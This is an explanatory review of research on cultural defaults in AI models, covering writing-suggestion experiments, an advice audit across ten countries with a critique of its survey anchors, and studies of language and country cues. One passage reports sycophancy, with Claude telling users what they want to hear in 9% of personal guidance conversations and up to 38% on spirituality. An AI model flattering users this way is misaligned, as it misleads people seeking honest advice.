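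The suggestions also made Americans write more like one another, and this effect was at least as large as it was among Indians. That points to a general loss of variety as well as a shift towards American style. The content of the essays shows both. An Indian who wrote about Diwali without suggestions described worshipping the goddess Laxmi and lighting earthen lamps. Another, who used suggestions, still mentioned lamps and fireworks but wrote more about family gatherings, gifts and happiness, which would suit almost any holiday. Agarwal and colleagues marked generic and Westernised phrases separately in such examples, but did not count how often each occurred.

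The first suggestions give clearer evidence of a default. GPT-4o always suggested Christmas first for festivals, almost always a Westerner for public figures, and pizza or sushi for food. Agarwal and colleagues count sushi as a sign of Western bias, and it is popular in the United States, but it could equally reflect models' tendency to mention Japan when they choose a culture as an example. Most Indian participants ignored these first suggestions, and the changes in what they chose to write about are too small to be reliable.

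### Follow-up experiments in 2026

Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026), in *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, adapted the experiment for 149 new participants and again found that Indians relied on GPT-4o more than Americans did. Suggestions made up 44% of the Indians' texts and 18% of the Americans'. All participants had AI suggestions, so the study does not retest the shift towards American style.

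In *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email*, Sakai, Shoda and colleagues (2026) tested whether the influence can work in the opposite direction. They had 86 Japanese and 89 American employees write difficult emails to a boss, such as one refusing a task, in their own language. The employees wrote the first email alone, then one with a direct AI draft and one with an indirect, apologetic AI draft. The researchers counted markers of indirectness and politeness per 100 words.

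Without help, the Japanese participants used more of these markers than the Americans. The direct draft lowered the Japanese participants' count by 3.7, while the indirect one hardly changed it. For Americans, the indirect draft raised the count by 4.9 and the direct one lowered it by only 0.5. On average, more than 85% of the final email came from the draft. When people keep that much of a draft, those whose own style differs most from it will change the most.

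The American figures also describe people who were willing to use AI. The analysis included only participants who opened both drafts, and 97% of the Japanese participants did so, compared with 64% of the American participants.

For each situation, Sakai and colleagues picked the most direct and the most indirect of six drafts from three models. The experiment therefore shows that a default can change people's writing in either direction, but not which style models use by default. A model that writes like an American would mainly change Japanese emails, and the reverse holds for a model that writes like a Japanese employee.

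## Whose norms does a model's personal advice follow?

When a user asks whether to leave a job or a marriage, the model's answer recommends a norm directly, with no plot or source text to interpret. Such questions are common. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and kept roughly 639,000 after filtering for unique users. According to the University of Michigan's *People are asking AI models for life advice. Is that prudent?*, about 6% of these asked for personal advice, most often about health (27%), careers (26%), relationships (12%) and money (11%).

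### An audit of advice in ten countries

In an April 2026 audit, Jeripity Venkata set out to test whether such advice follows local norms by giving ten dilemmas to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In one, the user is failing a degree that their parents chose and went into debt for, and wants to leave it for something they love. Others involve an arranged marriage, an unhappy marriage with young children, a job abroad for the eldest child of ageing parents, and therapy that the family considers shameful. Every dilemma ends with "What should I do?"

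The prompts came in four versions:

| Version | Language | Includes "I am from [country]" | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | English | No | United States |
| Language only | Local | No | The other nine |
| Language and country | Local | Yes | The other nine |
| Country only | English | Yes | The other nine |

Each model answered each prompt once, which makes 3 × 10 × (1 + 9 × 3) = 840 answers. Two model judges, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3, scored them from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist). The two judges' scores had a correlation of 0.575, which is only moderate. Jeripity Venkata then compared the scores with "anchors", which are World Values Survey results rescaled to run from 1 to 5:

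gap = judges' score − the country's anchor for that dilemma.

The average gap was +0.76, so the models appeared more individualist than the people they were advising. The gap was +1.85 for Nigeria and +0.82 for India. Japan was the only country with a negative gap (−0.43), which the paper attributes to an outdated stereotype of the Japanese as group-minded. The models also seemed to favor deference at work, as they tended to advise caution when the user was sure that a manager's decision was wrong.

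These gaps depend on the anchors as much as on the advice, and most of the anchors come from the wrong survey questions.

### Which questions do the anchors come from?

The paper lists the WVS item behind each anchor. In the World Values Survey questionnaire, four of the five item numbers belong to questions on other subjects:

| Dilemmas | What the audit says the item measures | What the item asks | Closer items in the same questionnaire |
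|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving the degree, challenging a manager, questioning a doctor | Attitudes to authority | Confidence in the government | Obedience in children, making one's parents proud |
| Giving up a career after marriage | Women's careers | Confidence in universities | Whether men have more right to scarce jobs |
| Arranged marriage, unhappy marriage | Attitudes to divorce | Whether greater respect for authority would be good or bad | Whether divorce is justifiable |
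| Moving abroad, reporting a relative's wrongdoing | Obedience | Whether men make better business executives | Adult children's duty to care for their parents |
| Seeing a therapist, missing a religious event | Religion | Importance of religion | None needed |

The survey data confirm that this is more than a mistake in the labels. In the World Values Survey's Nigerian data, 91% of people said that greater respect for authority would be a good thing. In the Japanese data, 81% said it would be a bad thing. On the item's scale from 1 (good) to 3 (bad), the averages are 1.100 for Nigeria and 2.794 for Japan, and the American data give 1.564. If Nigeria is set to 1 and Japan to 5, the United States comes out at

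1 + 4 × (1.564 − 1.100) ÷ (2.794 − 1.100) = 2.10.

The paper prints exactly these three values as its anchors for attitudes to divorce. The calculation therefore used answers about respect for authority.

This item also reveals a problem with the scale. According to the paper, an anchor of 1.00 or 5.00 means that a country's average lies at the end of the survey's response scale. That would require practically everyone in the country to give the same extreme answer, but 17% of Japanese respondents chose "don't mind". Japan gets a 5 here because it has the highest average in the comparison, and Nigeria gets a 1 because it has the lowest. These scores rank countries against one another and would change if the researcher added a more extreme country. They don't measure how individualist good advice for a Japanese user would be.

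The mix-up gives Mexico an anchor of 5.00, the most individualist value possible, for leaving the parents' chosen degree. That anchor is based on confidence in the government, and 54% of people in the Mexican data had none at all, which is little evidence of how they treat their parents. On the question about obedience, *Good manners, obedience and unselfishness*, which compares British parents' priorities with those elsewhere, reports that 57% of Mexicans consider it especially important in children, second only to Nigeria at 58%. Japan was lowest at 3%.

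Jeripity Venkata had GPT-4o independently match the dilemmas to survey variables, and its matches agreed fairly well with the original choices (kappa of 0.62). The check evidently missed the wrong questions. The gap is statistically significant, but a significance test cannot detect a wrong reference value.

### Where the national differences come from

The paper prints both the average scores and the anchors, so anyone can separate their effects. Averaging them by country reproduces the published gaps to within rounding:

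| Country | Average score of the advice | Average anchor | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 3.91 | 2.05 | +1.86 |
| Russia | 3.96 | 2.76 | +1.19 |
| China | 3.65 | 2.50 | +1.16 |
| Brazil | 4.13 | 3.24 | +0.89 |
| India | 3.04 | 2.22 | +0.82 |
| Germany | 4.22 | 3.51 | +0.70 |
| United States | 4.23 | 3.58 | +0.65 |
| South Korea | 3.87 | 3.34 | +0.54 |
| Mexico | 3.69 | 3.52 | +0.17 |
| Japan | 3.68 | 4.11 | −0.43 |

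The scores for advice to Nigerian and Japanese users differed by only 0.23 points. The gaps for the two countries differ by 2.29 points, and about nine-tenths of that difference comes from the anchors. The advice for Japan scored almost the same as the advice for Mexico and China, so there is no sign in these figures that the models treated Japanese users as unusually group-minded. Four of Japan's ten anchors are 5.00, the top of the judges' scale, so the gap on those dilemmas could not have been positive whatever the models wrote.

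Russia, China and Brazil all have larger gaps than India, although the paper emphasizes India's. India's advice stands out instead for being by far the least individualist.

The gaps, including Japan's reversal, therefore do not measure how far the advice is from local values. Models may still give Nigerians advice that is too individualist for most of them. Testing this would require at least the right survey items. Advice that Nigerians had written or rated would be better, because a survey average and a judge's score are in different units even when both run from 1 to 5.

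### What the advice scores show on their own

The judges' scores do not depend on the anchors, so comparisons between versions of a prompt are still valid. Responses to the unmarked English prompts averaged 4.23, well towards the individualist end of the scale. When the prompts named the country, responses for the other nine countries averaged 3.71 in English and 3.74 in the countries' own languages.

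The audit used English as Nigeria's local language, so Nigeria's "language only" prompts were identical to the unmarked American ones. This allows the cleanest comparison, though the paper does not draw it out. The Nigerian answers averaged 4.17, against 4.23 for the American set. The judges knew which country each answer was for, so the similar scores suggest that this knowledge did not bias them much, at least for these two countries. When the same prompts added "I am from Nigeria", the average fell to 3.78. Pooling the duplicates gives 60 answers on each side and a difference of about 0.42. Given the spread of DeepSeek's scores, the margin of error would be around 0.26 if the answers were independent.

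Naming a country did not always make the advice more collectivist. In English, the averages ranged from 3.05 for India to 4.40 for Germany, and Germany's average was higher than the average with no country named. The advice seems to have shifted towards the models' representation of each country, accurate or not. With only 30 answers for each country and version, small differences between countries mean little.

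Changing the language without naming the country had less effect, lowering the average from 4.23 to 3.94. Hindi had the lowest score, at 3.15, and accounted for about two-fifths of the fall. The other seven non-English languages averaged about 4.0. Using Hindi without naming India moved the advice nearly as far as naming India did, though the paper warns that formal Hindi can sound deferential and that Google Translate produced the prompts. The paper also says that Gemini becomes more individualist in a user's own language, but its appendix reports that Gemini shifted 0.75 standard deviations towards collectivism between unmarked English and the local language, the largest such shift of the three models. *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (2026) examines how language affects advice, using twelve languages and eight models.

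The strongest result is that the models consistently treated the decision as the user's own to make. The judges scored autonomy separately, and DeepSeek's scores averaged about 4.6 out of 5, with Claude at 4.62, GPT-5.4 at 4.64 and Gemini at 4.37. Scores were high for every dilemma.

Two of the other results are harder to interpret. DeepSeek's average for family orientation was 2.77, which the paper interprets as a sign that the models play down family obligations. But the judges' instructions define 1 as strongly collectivist and 5 as strongly individualist for all the scores. If the judges followed them, an average of 2.77 means that the advice leaned slightly towards the family.

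The finding of deference at work has a similar problem. The anchors for that dilemma average about 3.4, so advice with a negative gap scored below 3.4 but could still be on the individualist side of the midpoint. The other two dilemmas with the same anchors did not produce the same result, so the models probably were more cautious about the manager. But that caution may not be deference. The user has just explained that open objections can "seriously damage my career", and an adviser thinking only of the user's interests might also recommend keeping quiet.

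### Do the dilemmas invite individualist advice?

In most of the dilemmas, the user says what they want. The student hates the degree "deeply" and feels suffocated. The newly married woman says, "I do not want to give up my career." The relatives pressure the user, shame them or call them selfish. An adviser from almost anywhere might sympathise with the user, so the high autonomy scores may partly reflect how the dilemmas are told.

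Some of the dilemmas hardly test individualism. In one, the user has had severe anxiety for nearly a year, and a doctor has recommended a therapist. Advice to see the therapist follows medical opinion, yet the audit's scale counts it as choosing oneself over the family. In another, the user knows that a relative is harming people outside the family. The scale counts advice to report the relative as individualist, even though reporting puts strangers' interests before the family's.

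Reversing the wishes would help separate these explanations. For example, a user might want to turn down a job abroad and stay near their parents, while their friends call this a waste of talent. If the model still nudged the user towards the job, that would be evidence of an individualist norm. If it supported staying, it would be following the user's wish, which would produce high autonomy scores in both versions of the dilemma. The same dilemma with no stated wish would serve as the baseline.

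### Real dilemmas from Reddit

*Growth First, Care Second?* (Chen, Choi and colleagues, 2026) used 5,728 dilemmas that people had posted on four Reddit forums, which covered careers, friendship, advice from men, and advice from women. The posts came from an existing dataset that had reduced each one to two options with their pros and cons. In one, a woman has to choose between moving to a city and staying in a small town.

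GPT-4o named the main value behind each option, such as fulfilment for the city and stability for the small town. Two of the researchers checked 800 of these labels and accepted 92%. A clustering program then sorted the 2,288 different values into four groups, which GPT-4o named exploration and growth, achievement and impact, security and stability, and benevolence and connection.

GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose one option for each dilemma. For any two groups *i* and *j*, Chen and colleagues calculated

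winning rate of *i* over *j* = dilemmas where the model preferred *i* ÷ dilemmas where *i* and *j* were in conflict.

A group's overall score is the average of its three win rates, and 0.5 means it won as often as it lost. In all three models, the benevolence and connection group scored significantly lower than every other group. Exploration and growth also beat security and stability, but had no clear lead over achievement. Reversing the order of the options changed only about 7.5% of the choices.

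This is better evidence of what models prefer in everyday situations than the audit, because there are many more dilemmas and researchers did not write them to make a point. But Chen and colleagues did not compare countries, so the result cannot show whether the preference is Western. They also did not compare the models' choices with what people would advise. Someone who asks strangers whether to stay loyal to a friend may be asking because the friend treats them badly, and in that case most people might also advise against loyalty. The most common conflict in the friendship forum was between security and connection, which fits this explanation.

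The study uses real problems but, like a questionnaire, fixes the possible answers. The models had to return only the option they chose, so they could not suggest a compromise such as moving to the city and coming home at weekends.

### Do Chinese models give different advice?

If models learn their norms from the country where developers build them, Chinese and American models should favour different values. In *Cultural Representation Bias and Alignment Divergence in Large Language Models*, Kan, He and colleagues (2026) report a three-stage audit in which Western models consistently prioritised individualist values such as autonomy, while Chinese models favoured relational ones such as harmony. The researchers attribute this difference to the pretraining text and then to training on human feedback, and recommend that developers build locally aligned models.

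The Reddit results don't fit this contrast well. DeepSeek comes from a Chinese company, but it ranked benevolence and connection last, as GPT-4o and Gemini did. It also preferred growth to connection in every forum, although the difference was not statistically significant in the men's forum. In the survey research described earlier, the DeepSeek models were the furthest from China on Hofstede's dimensions.

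These findings could still be compatible. DeepSeek is one developer, the Reddit posts were in English, and a model could favor "harmony" in a list of social values without advising someone to stay with a particular unkind friend. A four-page workshop paper is also limited evidence for a claim about two groups of models. The findings don't yet justify expecting a model to recommend harmony just because its developer is Chinese.

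### What Claude's users get

Unlike outside auditors, researchers at Anthropic have access to a very large number of real conversations. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) sampled 700,000 conversations with Claude from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 in which the answer depended more on judgement than on facts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced 91% of the sample. To protect users' privacy, a Claude model read the conversations and gave short labels to the values expressed in the answers, identifying 3,307 different values.

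The most common values had to do with service, led by "helpfulness" (23.4% of conversations) and "professionalism" (22.9%). Huang and colleagues identified the values distinctive to each task by comparing how often each value appeared in that task with how often it would appear by chance. "Healthy boundaries" and "mutual respect" appeared more often than chance would predict in relationship advice.

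"Healthy boundaries" sounds like the language of English-speaking therapists and suggests an individualist norm. But a value can be distinctive of relationship advice without appearing in most of it. The label could also cover different recommendations, from cutting off a violent partner to asking a mother-in-law to ring before she visits. Huang and colleagues warn that short English labels may underrepresent other cultures' perspectives. If Claude advised a user in Hindi to handle a relative tactfully, the English label might add a cultural meaning that the advice did not have. The study also does not compare users from different countries.

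It is more informative about how Claude responds to values that users state. Claude supported those values in about 43% of all conversations, strongly in 28.2% and mildly in 14.5%. Users expressed values in only 64.3% of conversations, so Claude supported them in about two-thirds of the conversations where they did. Claude rarely resisted strongly (3.0%), and mostly did so when users wanted harmful content. It was more likely to reframe a user's values in conversations about mental health and relationships, for example by answering a wish for self-improvement with emotional validation.

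This makes it more plausible that the audit's models were following the user's stated wishes. It also means unmarked prompts may reveal little about the advice a particular user gets. Someone who writes "my family comes first, so how do I turn this job down kindly?" has given the model a norm to follow without mentioning a country.

### What should advice be compared with?

Even with the right survey questions, the audit would assume that good advice matches the average opinion in the user's country. *How Well Do LLMs Represent Values Across Cultures?* (2024) made a similar assumption when it tested whether advice upheld the values that Hofstede's dimensions assign to a country. It found that models recognised differences between countries' values but did not always uphold those values in advice. Whether that is a failure depends on what an adviser should do.

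There is a good case for matching a model's advice to national norms. A woman in Kano who refuses the husband her family has chosen will have to live with the consequences among people who share her family's expectations, and the developer in California will not. Advice that ignores those expectations may be bad advice. A few models also advise people all over the world, and if they all favour growth over connection, as Chen and colleagues found, they could gradually make people's decisions more alike. A national average at least gives outsiders a public standard that the developer did not choose.

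But the person asking is often not typical of their country. People rarely ask whether to go through with an arranged marriage if they and everyone around them are happy with it. Even in Nigeria, 42% of respondents did not pick obedience as an especially important quality in children. A common opinion can also be wrong. The WVS also includes a question on whether it is justifiable for a man to beat his wife, and hardly anyone would want a model to adjust its advice to a battered woman according to her country's average answer.

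Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues (2024) argue for aligning models with individuals instead, because grouping people can hide their differences and even stereotype them. On this view, the model should find out what the user cares about and help them act on it. It would help both a daughter who wants to obey her parents and one who wants to defy them, wherever they live. Because the model would support a choice to obey, critics might have a weaker case than it seems for calling this approach individualist. Their objection has more force where families make such decisions together and only one member is talking to the model.

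The greater danger is sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear. In Anthropic's figures, quoted by Willison (2026), Claude was sycophantic in 9% of personal guidance conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. A model has only the user's account of a quarrel. If it adopts the user's view of their husband as well as the user's values, its advice may help end a marriage that a wiser friend would have tried to save. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as its predecessor in relationship guidance, so developers can reduce sycophancy and still have models follow the individual's values.

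A developer could also defend some norms on grounds other than how many people hold them, such as preventing serious harm. In the therapy dilemma, a conscientious doctor in Lagos should recommend treatment for a year of severe anxiety just as one in Berlin would, even if more patients' relatives disapprove in Lagos. It is hard to decide which norms qualify. Medical evidence supports treating severe anxiety, whereas "follow your passion" is a view about how to live that a developer could easily mistake for common sense. Anthropic says in its own report that many questions remain open about what good guidance from AI means and how to measure it.

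How to judge the same result depends on the standard chosen. In English, naming India lowered the score to 3.05, while naming Germany raised it to 4.40. Someone who wants advice to follow national norms could welcome that difference if it matched what Indians and Germans want. Someone who cares about the individual would object that two users with the same problems and wishes got different recommendations because of one sentence about where they come from. Jeripity Venkata acknowledges that the audit did not measure what users in these countries want.

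For most of the audit's dilemmas, respect for the individual's own values seems the best starting point, with limits where someone could be seriously harmed. National norms still matter as facts about the user's situation. A model can tell the woman in Kano how her relatives are likely to react, who in the family might speak for her and what she could lose by refusing, without telling her she ought to accept.

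## Does naming a country or changing the language alter the default?

A user in Ankara can signal where they are by writing in Turkish or by saying that they live in Turkey. Researchers need to vary these two cues separately, because comparing a plain English prompt with a Turkish prompt that mentions Turkey can't show which change mattered. Most people write in their own language and don't mention their country, while many tests of cultural alignment name a country in English.

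In *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues prompted models in English and in the local language, each with and without a sentence such as "I live in Turkey". In one of their examples, GPT-4o answered orange when asked in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is. When asked about pumpkins in Japan, it answered green, the usual colour there. The model could give the local answer, but asking in Japanese was not enough to elicit it.

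### What changes with the language?

The language of the prompt strongly affects the place a model assumes. *StereoTales* (2026) recorded where the characters came from in stories by 23 models. Hindi prompts mostly produced South Asian characters, Arabic prompts Middle Eastern ones and Chinese prompts East Asian ones. In the English stories, 37% of the characters with a known origin were Latin American and 33% were North American. Similarly, Wang and Suresh found that answers in Chinese almost never relied on US rules.

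Values seem to change less. *Calibrated to Whom?* (2026) tested a system called JEV with American and Saudi personas, which are instructions to answer as a particular kind of person. On a scale from 0 (its answers with American personas) to 1 (its answers with Saudi personas), JEV's answers without a persona scored 0.08 in English and 0.06 in Arabic. Switching to Arabic did not bring its default answers closer to those it gave with Saudi personas.

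Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, looked for the effect of language in free text. They asked three Gemma models and three OpenAI models to imagine surveying people, for example ten random people, on a topic and to write down the responses. The prompts were in English, Danish, Dutch or Portuguese and named no country. GPT-3.5-turbo labelled each imagined response as for, against or neither, which gives

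value polarity = responses in favour ÷ (responses in favour + responses against).

If six imagined people support something, three oppose it and one is undecided, the score is 6 ÷ 9, or 0.67. The human equivalent is the share of a country's survey respondents who take the "for" side. Rystrøm and colleagues then ranked the topics by score for the model and for the country, and measured cultural alignment as the correlation between the two rankings. A model that overstated support for everything could still appear well aligned if it ranked the topics in the same order as the country's respondents did.

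A model counted as US-centric in a language if it matched American opinion better than opinion in places where people speak that language natively. All six models were US-centric in English, five in Dutch, three in Danish and none in Portuguese. Greater language ability did not reliably improve alignment. Gemma models with better language scores were better aligned in all four languages, but among the OpenAI models this held only in English, and in Dutch the relationship was negative.

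These differences are between poor matches, since the highest alignment was about 0.4, while most pairs of countries in the study correlate with each other at 0.7 to 0.95. The models' stances also varied when the researchers repeated a topic, and a model's consistency predicted its alignment better than its language ability did. An imagined survey measures a model's predictions of what people think, which may differ from its recommendations.

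*Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (Negru, Lemnaru et al., 2026) used 281 claims from Kialo, an online debating site. Four models set out the arguments on both sides of each claim and then agreed or disagreed, once in English and once in Chinese. Each answer counted towards one or more of Hofstede's cultural dimensions, on a scale from −2 to 2. For example, disagreeing that "Unpaid internships should be banned" counted as accepting unequal power, although someone might oppose a ban for economic reasons.

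Most scores did not differ significantly between the two languages. Some dimensions had few relevant claims (only 24 for long-term orientation), so the test could have missed modest changes.

Negru and colleagues also conclude that models reflect the values of their country of origin. The evidence is weak because their main comparison includes only claims on which the two American models and the two Chinese ones disagreed, which exaggerates the contrast. Across all relevant claims, GPT-4.1 scores 0.15 for individualism in English, while DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5 both score 0.13 in Chinese.

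### Does stating a country have more effect?

Naming a country or changing the language usually changes a model's default answers on questionnaires. In *LLMs and Cultural Values*, Rigouts Terryn and Bulté (2026) asked ten models 63 questions from Hofstede's survey and the World Values Survey in 11 languages, with and without an instruction to take a particular cultural perspective. Both the language and the instruction changed the answers, but the instruction brought them closer to the answers of people in the country than using the matching language did. Combining the two brought them no closer than giving the instruction in English.

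Neither naming a country nor changing the language removed the default. Whatever the prompt, models from every country of origin leaned towards the values of the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan. Their answers were fairly neutral on most topics and progressive on some, such as social tolerance. The neutral answers may partly explain why Japan is on the list, since they are closest to countries whose averages are also near the middle of the scale.

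*Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) found that models resembled American respondents slightly less when they answered in Chinese, when the prompt told them they were from China, or when they came from a Chinese company. Combining these factors had mixed results. Wedgwood and colleagues found that some of the shifts caused by a country cue did not bring the model closer to that country's population.

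### Advice in Korean and advice from a "Korean speaker"

Researchers often ask a model to answer in English as a native speaker of another language, as a convenient substitute for using that language. In *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*, Won and Hu tested whether the two methods produce the same advice. They took 600 questions from the Interpersonal Skills forum on Stack Exchange, 150 each about work, friends, relationships and family. Eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, answered the questions in English without a persona. For each of 12 other languages, the models also answered translated questions in that language, and the researchers translated the answers back into English. The models then answered the original questions in English as a native speaker of each language.

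One user complains that her boyfriend always responds to criticism with "I didn't mean to". When answering in Korean, GPT-5.5 suggests telling him, "I hope you won't hear my feedback as an attack". When the user is described as a Korean speaker writing in English, it suggests "I need you to acknowledge that instead of defending yourself".

Across all the questions, the persona answers used more words about friendship, helping and positive feelings. But GPT-4o, acting as judge, rated them as less formal, less attentive to the other person's feelings and less concrete. They also gave less help with planning what to say and anticipating the reaction. The persona generally made advice more direct, though how much varied by language. Claude Sonnet 5, judging a subset of the answers, mostly agreed on the direction of the differences.

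In a separate test, the models had to choose one of three actions. Redirection includes compromise, mediation and changing how the two people communicate:

| | Confrontation | Redirection | Disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, no persona | 34.1% | 52.0% | 13.9% |
| English, native-speaker persona | 32.3% | 53.4% | 14.3% |
| Other language | 28.8% | 57.6% | 13.5% |

Changing the language had more effect here than changing the persona, the reverse of the questionnaire result. The finding here also differs from Jeripity Venkata's advice audit, where naming the country had more effect than changing the language. One likely reason is that the audit's label describes the user, who says "I am from India" and has to live with the decision, while Won and Hu's persona describes the adviser and doesn't specify the user's background.

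Translation might also have softened the questions or the answers. When Won and Hu kept only the best-translated questions, the answers given with the persona and those given in the other language still differed in the same direction on confrontation and redirection in all 12 languages. Their study does not show which answers are closer to the advice Koreans would give, because no Korean speakers answered the questions. The dilemmas also come from an English-language forum and may reflect its users' assumptions.

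### Do models lack other norms or fail to use them?

A better prompt may be enough to get a model to use a country's norms if it has already learned them, but otherwise the model needs new information.

Veselovsky and colleagues' results suggest that models often fail to use what they know. Their questions offer an American option and a local one, such as George and Sergey as common names. They define

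explicit–implicit gap = share of local answers in English with the country stated − share in the local language without it.

The gap was usually above 10 percentage points and reached 68 for one small model in Bengali. Larger models had smaller gaps, with 20 points for Llama 3.1 70B compared with 37 for the 8B version. Adding a single local word to the prompt, such as the name of a dish or currency, removed most of the gap.

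But this comparison changes both the language and the country cue, so weak ability in Bengali could account for part of the gap. Many of the questions also have no right answer unless the prompt names a place. GPT-4o sensibly declined to answer 64% of the questions about cities when the prompt gave no context. When no country was stated, Gemma 2 9B chose the local option 55 to 62% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The figure for American questions was 60%, so on this test the model was often close to guessing and had no firm American default.

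Other studies have found a similar gap with tasks closer to ordinary use. *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (2026) found that models reproduced a country's gender patterns when asked about them directly, but favoured men when writing media content in local languages. Testing only in English with the country named would have understated this skew. Negru and colleagues point out that the gap in *How Well Do LLMs Represent Values Across Cultures?*, described earlier, persisted even when the prompt gave a country persona.

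Arif and colleagues looked for the missing knowledge inside three models. They recorded each model's internal state, the long lists of numbers it uses to represent text, just before the answer began, with and without a country in the prompt. Of the 75 countries, naming the United States changed this state least in all three models. The more a country's name changed the state, the more it tended to improve the advice (correlations of 0.49 to 0.65). One would expect this if the models already assumed something close to the United States.

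Chelombitko, Chelombitko and Hämäläinen (2026), in *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded*, make a stronger claim. They tested 18 open models on 270 mythological roles from ten cultures. They gave each model sentences like "Thor embodies the role of the supreme sky god" and trained a simple classifier to identify the culture from the internal state. The average results were:

| Test | What the model sees | Correct |
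|---|---|---|
| Classifier reads the culture from the internal state | The name and the role | 79% |
| Model picks the name from ten options | The culture, the role and ten names | 67% |
| Model writes the name | The culture and the role | 26% |

Chelombitko and colleagues conclude that the models represent the culture but lose it when they produce an answer. The results show that models recognise more than they can produce, but not that the right name was available inside the model each time it gave a wrong one. The first two tests show the model the name, while the last requires the model to recall it. Someone might recognise Perun as a Slavic god without being able to name the Slavic god of the sky. A classifier given only the spelling of the names also scored 60%.

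When a model failed all five wordings of a question, its five answers began with the same word only 1.1% of the time, so these results also do not show that models generally fall back on the gods best known in English. The clearest substitution was in the multiple-choice test, where models chose the Greek equivalent in 49% of their errors on Roman roles. Changing the language had mixed effects. English worked better for Greek and Egyptian names, while the local language worked slightly better for Chinese and Finnish ones. These questions tested facts about mythology, and models may respond differently to questions about norms.

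Yu, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Entangled in Representations*, found signs that some knowledge really is missing. Their method, CultureScope, first asks a model a question, such as where Greeks like to go on holiday. It then copies the internal state from the answer into a second prompt that asks for a list of cultural items. The list for Greece might include Mykonos and Santorini. An item's distinctiveness for a culture is

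(observed count − expected count)² ÷ expected count,

counting only items that appear more often than expected. To measure how far one culture blurs into another, the researchers add up the distinctiveness of the first culture's items that are also distinctive of the second.

In Llama 3.1 8B, Chinese items overlapped strongly with South Korean ones, and Iranian items with Azerbaijani ones. Assam, Azerbaijan and Ethiopia contributed little to other cultures' lists. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the model containing little information about these three cultures, and warn against treating it as evidence that the model is fair.

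They also report a Western-dominance bias, but the evidence is weak. In a multiple-choice test, three models picked a wrong answer from a "high-resource" culture 18 to 20% of the time, compared with 16 to 18% for each of the other wrong answers. The high-resource group includes Algeria, China, Iran and Mexico as well as Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States. At most, the models slightly favoured cultures with well-documented languages.

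*Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* gives a clearer case of missing knowledge. For six of the eight models, cultural knowledge scores did not differ significantly between English and Igbo prompts. Scores were already low in English, so the switch to Igbo did not cause the low scores. Igbo prompts mainly made the writing less fluent. Naming a country may therefore be enough to get a model to mention a well-documented custom, but it can't make the model produce an Igbo custom it never learned.

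### What does a country label cost?

Naming a country can replace one default with another, narrower one. Veselovsky and colleagues had models write 30 stories for each of 24 prompts, with and without a stated country, and measured how similar the stories were. Stating the country made the stories more alike in all five models, although the change for GPT-4o (from 0.317 to 0.324) is within the margin of error. A model judge also rated the stories with a stated country as more stereotypical.

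The researchers then tried a method called steering. They calculated the average difference that stating a country makes to the internal state, and added it while the model answered a prompt that named no country. The table shows the similarity between stories by Gemma 2 9B, where a higher number means less variety:

| Language | No country | Country stated | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 0.367 | 0.400 | 0.359 |
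| English | 0.285 | 0.339 | 0.286 |
| French | 0.341 | 0.374 | 0.352 |
| Russian | 0.265 | 0.312 | 0.283 |
| Turkish | 0.396 | 0.434 | 0.411 |

Steering preserved most of the variety, and the judge rated the steered stories as less stereotypical than those with a stated country. But steering was less effective than stating the country at making answers local. On questions about names, Gemma chose the local option 61% of the time with no country stated, 74% with steering and 91% with the country stated. No readers from these countries judged the stories, and Liu and Shu showed that similarity scores can also change with the length of a text.

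Training a model to match national survey answers can reduce variety much further. Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, gave six small models personas from 14 countries and fine-tuned them on World Values Survey responses. Every model's answers moved closer to those of real respondents, by up to 11.9 points out of 100. But differences between personas from different countries shrank from 17–32 points to under 11, compared with 37.9 among real respondents. The tuned models chose close to one distinct option per question, compared with an average of 3.6 among real respondents.

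A model can score higher on the usual alignment measures by giving everyone the most common answer. When asked how often they attend religious services, 39% of respondents gave the most common answer. A model that always gives that answer will match more people than one whose answers vary as much as people's do, but it will be wrong about the other 61%. Zhang and colleagues tested only survey answers, so the loss of variety in stories or advice could be larger or smaller.

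Naming a country also doesn't prevent false claims about its customs from affecting the advice. When Arif and colleagues named the country but stated the opposite of its documented norm, only 16 to 43% of the free-text advice followed the documented norm, compared with 58 to 75% when they named the country alone. A user who repeats a stereotype about their in-laws' country may therefore get advice based on it.

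Telling the model what matters in the situation may work as well as naming a country. For scenarios that involved a particular value, such as avoiding offence, Arif and colleagues stated only the value. The advice then matched the documented norm 61 to 75% of the time, compared with 63 to 77% when they stated only the country. They chose each value to fit the norm, so users' own descriptions might work less well. But users can describe preferences that their nationality doesn't reveal, such as a Nigerian woman's wish to make a decision without her parents.

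## Do survey answers and free text give the same picture of one model?

If survey scores predicted what a model writes, researchers could skip most of the slow work of collecting and coding text. The findings so far don't show whether they do, because the survey and free-text findings mostly come from different models, topics and prompts. For example, Tao and colleagues placed GPT-4o on the secular side of the values map, but the stories full of heritage and homecoming came from the smaller GPT-4o-mini.

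A fair comparison would test one version of one model on the same value in multiple choice and in free text, with the same cues about the user's country, language and background. The researcher would score both sets of answers on a common scale. For example, she might ask the model 100 times whether a couple or their parents should have the final say over a wedding, then ask it for wedding advice 100 times, and compare the share of answers that favour the couple in each format.

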